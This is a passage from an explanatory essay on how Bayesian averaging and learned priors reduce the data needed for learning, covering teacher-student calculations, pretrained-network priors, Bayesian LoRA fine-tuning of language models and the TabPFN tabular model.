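images to match what the single fit did with 100. The figure is crude because the measured sizes are so far apart, but the direction is clear: the average with 100 images was less accurate than the MAP solution with 50. In this case averaging cost data instead of saving it, at least in terms of accuracy.

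For the linear teacher-student model, where the prior and likelihood are correct, we can calculate $n^*$ exactly. The table shows how many examples per weight each single fit needs to match the log loss of the average.

| Examples per weight given to the average | Noise variance | Needed by MAP, correct prior | Needed by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
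| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100.5 | 101.5 |

In every row, averaging improves on MAP by about as much as adding half an example per weight would. This saves about a third of the data in the first row and almost none in the last, and the noise level hardly affects it. The improvement over maximum likelihood is much larger when the noise is heavy, but, as before, most of it comes from the prior.

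Networks with hidden layers can gain more from averaging than linear models can. In the teacher-student experiments of Murfet and colleagues, a MAP fit would have needed between 1.1 and 2.4 times as much data to match an average over the weights of the last two layers. Even the top of that range is below 3.6, the factor by which flipping a fifth of the labels increases the data needed.

### How a prior replaces examples

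Suppose we estimate a single number from $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, starting from a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$. The posterior variance is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}+\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

The prior has the same effect on the variance as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra measurements. If $\tau=0.5$, that is four measurements when $\sigma=1$ and sixteen when $\sigma=2$. A good prior therefore replaces more measurements as the noise increases. A prior centred on the wrong value has just as much influence, but it pulls the estimate towards that wrong value.

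Prior knowledge helps to explain why people need so few examples. Someone who hears the definition of a schmister already knows what sisters and ages are. A network that starts with a Gaussian prior centred on zero has no such knowledge, and averaging over its weights does not supply it. Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. Large language models can now apply a definition given once in a prompt, but only after training on vast amounts of text.

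### Priors learned from pretrained networks

The usual way to reuse a pretrained network is to start training from its weights. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, turned the pretrained network into a prior instead. They took an image network that had learned from ImageNet without labels and used SWAG to fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to its weights. For the new task, the prior for those weights was

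$$w\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\lambda\Sigma).$$

They chose $\lambda$ on held-out data from the new task. Without this rescaling, the prior would be far too narrow, because a million images can pin down weights that suit ImageNet but not the new task. In the formula above, multiplying the variance by $\lambda$ means the prior counts for $1/\lambda$ times as many examples. The covariance matters as well as the mean, since it shows which changes to the weights did little harm on the first task. Replacing it with an equal variance in every direction lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 at every sample size tested.

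This experiment separates the effect of the prior from that of averaging. On four image datasets with varying numbers of training images, the methods generally ranked as follows, from most to least accurate:

1. averaging with the learned prior
2. a single fit with the learned prior
3. a single fit that started from the pretrained weights
4. averaging with a prior centred on zero
5. a single fit with a prior centred on zero

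Averaging helped with both priors, and helped more with the learned one. But a single fit with pretraining was more accurate than an average without it, so the information from ImageNet improved accuracy more than averaging did. Averaging compared better on log loss. On CIFAR-10, the average with the zero-centred prior had a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning, although it was less accurate.

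The average also clearly beat a deep ensemble of the same size, whereas in many experiments without pretraining, ensembles came close to sampled averages. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out that members of a fine-tuned ensemble all start from the same weights and tend to stay near the same solution, so their predictions are similar. The learned prior helped most, in relative terms, at intermediate sample sizes. The team did not test wrong labels, so their results don't show whether the advantage of averaging under a good prior grows with noise.

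### Fine-tuning language models on small datasets

Sampling all the weights of a language model is impractical, so researchers average over a small addition to them. The usual addition is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=9$, the correction has about 74,000 weights instead of nearly 17 million. Bayesian versions learn a distribution over $A$ and $B$ and average the predictions of several draws. This is still costly, according to *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), which tries to reduce the number of weights further.

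*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) tested how the benefit changes with sample size. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on nested training sets from WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common-sense reasoning. With the smallest sets, Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than maximum-likelihood or MAP fits, but the scores of all the methods converged as the sets grew. Supporters of averaging predict this pattern for scarce data, although the experiment did not vary the noise.

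In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six question-answering datasets, and their figures show what such a gain consists of. Temperature scaling, the simplest alternative to averaging, divides a trained model's scores by one number to make its probabilities less extreme. BLoB is an earlier Bayesian version of LoRA.

| Method | WinoGrande, small: accuracy | WinoGrande, small: log loss | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: log loss |
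|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 68.0% | 2.75 | 64.9% | 1.64 |
| MAP with temperature scaling | 67.0% | 0.68 | 64.9% | 0.90 |
| BLoB | 69.1% | 0.63 | 68.8% | 0.78 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 0.79 | 68.9% | 0.77 |

The MAP fit was extremely overconfident. On WinoGrande, the fine-tuned model chose the right answer 68% of the time, but its log loss was far worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving both answers a probability of 50%. If it had given every preferred answer a probability of 68%, its log loss would have been 0.63, the same as the best Bayesian result. Almost all of the improvement in log loss on this dataset therefore came from making the model less confident, which does not require a posterior.

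Averaging helped more on some other tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, both Bayesian methods raised accuracy by about four points, which temperature scaling cannot do. Across the six datasets, Bayesian-LoRA was 0.3 to 4 points more accurate than MAP. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, temperature scaling lowered the log loss only from 2.17 to 1.96. Bayesian-LoRA lowered it to 0.51 but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Accuracy gains this small replace few training examples for someone who needs correct answers more than reliable probabilities.

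### TabPFN, a network that outputs an approximate average

TabPFN, a model for data in tables, avoids sampling a new posterior for each dataset. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how they trained it:

1. Draw an artificial dataset from a program that invents relationships between columns. The program combines small networks, decision trees and other functions in a random causal graph, and adds noise at each step.
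2. Hide some of the target values.
3. Give the network the whole table and adjust its weights so that it assigns higher probability to the hidden values.
4. Repeat with new datasets, about 100 million in all.

The proof that averaging is optimal explains why this works. The program defines a prior, and the network's expected log loss equals that of the Bayesian average under this prior plus the divergence between their predictions. Training that lowers the loss therefore brings the network's predictions closer to the average.

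A user then gives TabPFN a real table, and it predicts the missing targets without further training. Its predictions approximate an average over the processes that might have generated the table, not over the network's own weights, which are fixed after training. Ordinary optimisation on a huge amount of artificial data has therefore produced an approximate Bayesian average for small real datasets.

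Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. For classification, they scaled a measure of ranking quality so that the worst method on each dataset scored 0 and the best scored 1. TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings. CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after four hours of tuning.

With half the training rows, TabPFN matched the accuracy that CatBoost, with default settings, reached on all of them. Combining the artificial prior with averaging therefore improved accuracy as much as doubling CatBoost's data would have, though a tuned CatBoost would probably have needed fewer extra rows. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from averaging, because it did not include a single best fit under the same prior.

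To test noisy inputs, Hollmann and colleagues created outliers by multiplying 2% of the cells by random numbers. TabPFN handled the outliers at least as well as the other methods did, and much better than an ordinary network. This test doesn't show how well TabPFN handles wrong labels, which would need a separate test.

### Results since the first small-data version

The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows of clean numbers and the second up to 10,000. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) was designed for 50,000, and TabPFN-3 extended the range to a million. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the models' developer, Prior Labs, describes a successor that keeps this row limit and raises the column limit from 2,000 to 6,000. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, the new model leads AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many conventional models, by 130 Elo points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning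 about 68% of comparisons.

In the same report, tuned and ensembled ordinary networks remained ahead in parts of BeyondArena, a benchmark with more varied data. They did better on large datasets, on predictions for later dates and on predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods on predictions for later dates and new groups. Prior Labs had changed the artificial data to include more tables in which the test cases come from a new group, so part of the progress came from people noticing what the prior lacked and adding it.

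Medicine, where small datasets are common, provides a counterexample. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no general advantage for the foundation models over older methods. A prior that covers many kinds of table may add little when it contains nothing specific to the patients and measurements being studied.

### Removed or moved?

In the threshold example, a learner with 1,024 possible thresholds needs 10 bits, which takes at least 10 clean labels, or 36 labels if a fifth of them are flipped. If pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to 16, the learner needs only 4 bits, which takes at least 4 clean labels or 15 noisy ones. Pretraining leaves less to learn, but each noisy label still carries 0.28 bits, so noise still multiplies the number of labels needed by 3.6.

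The missing 6 bits came from ImageNet for the image priors of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, and from text for language models. Marcus also used ImageNet, a collection of about a million pictures, to illustrate data hunger. For both images and language, the need for data has moved from the new task to an earlier one, which is very useful in practice when many people can reuse the result.

TabPFN is different because its 100 million training datasets are synthetic. Its developers supplied the information in them by choosing which relationships, kinds of noise and missing values to generate. This replaces real training data with assumptions and computing time, so the predictions will be good only if real tables resemble the synthetic ones.

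*Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that the performance of these tabular models still depends heavily on how many labelled examples they receive. In Hollmann and colleagues' experiments, removing training rows hurt TabPFN, as it did every other method. A prior can help a model learn more from 200 noisy records if they resemble something the prior's makers anticipated. Otherwise, the remaining options are to collect more records or check the labels. If a fifth of the 200 labels were flipped, correcting them all would add as much information as collecting about 520 more noisy records.
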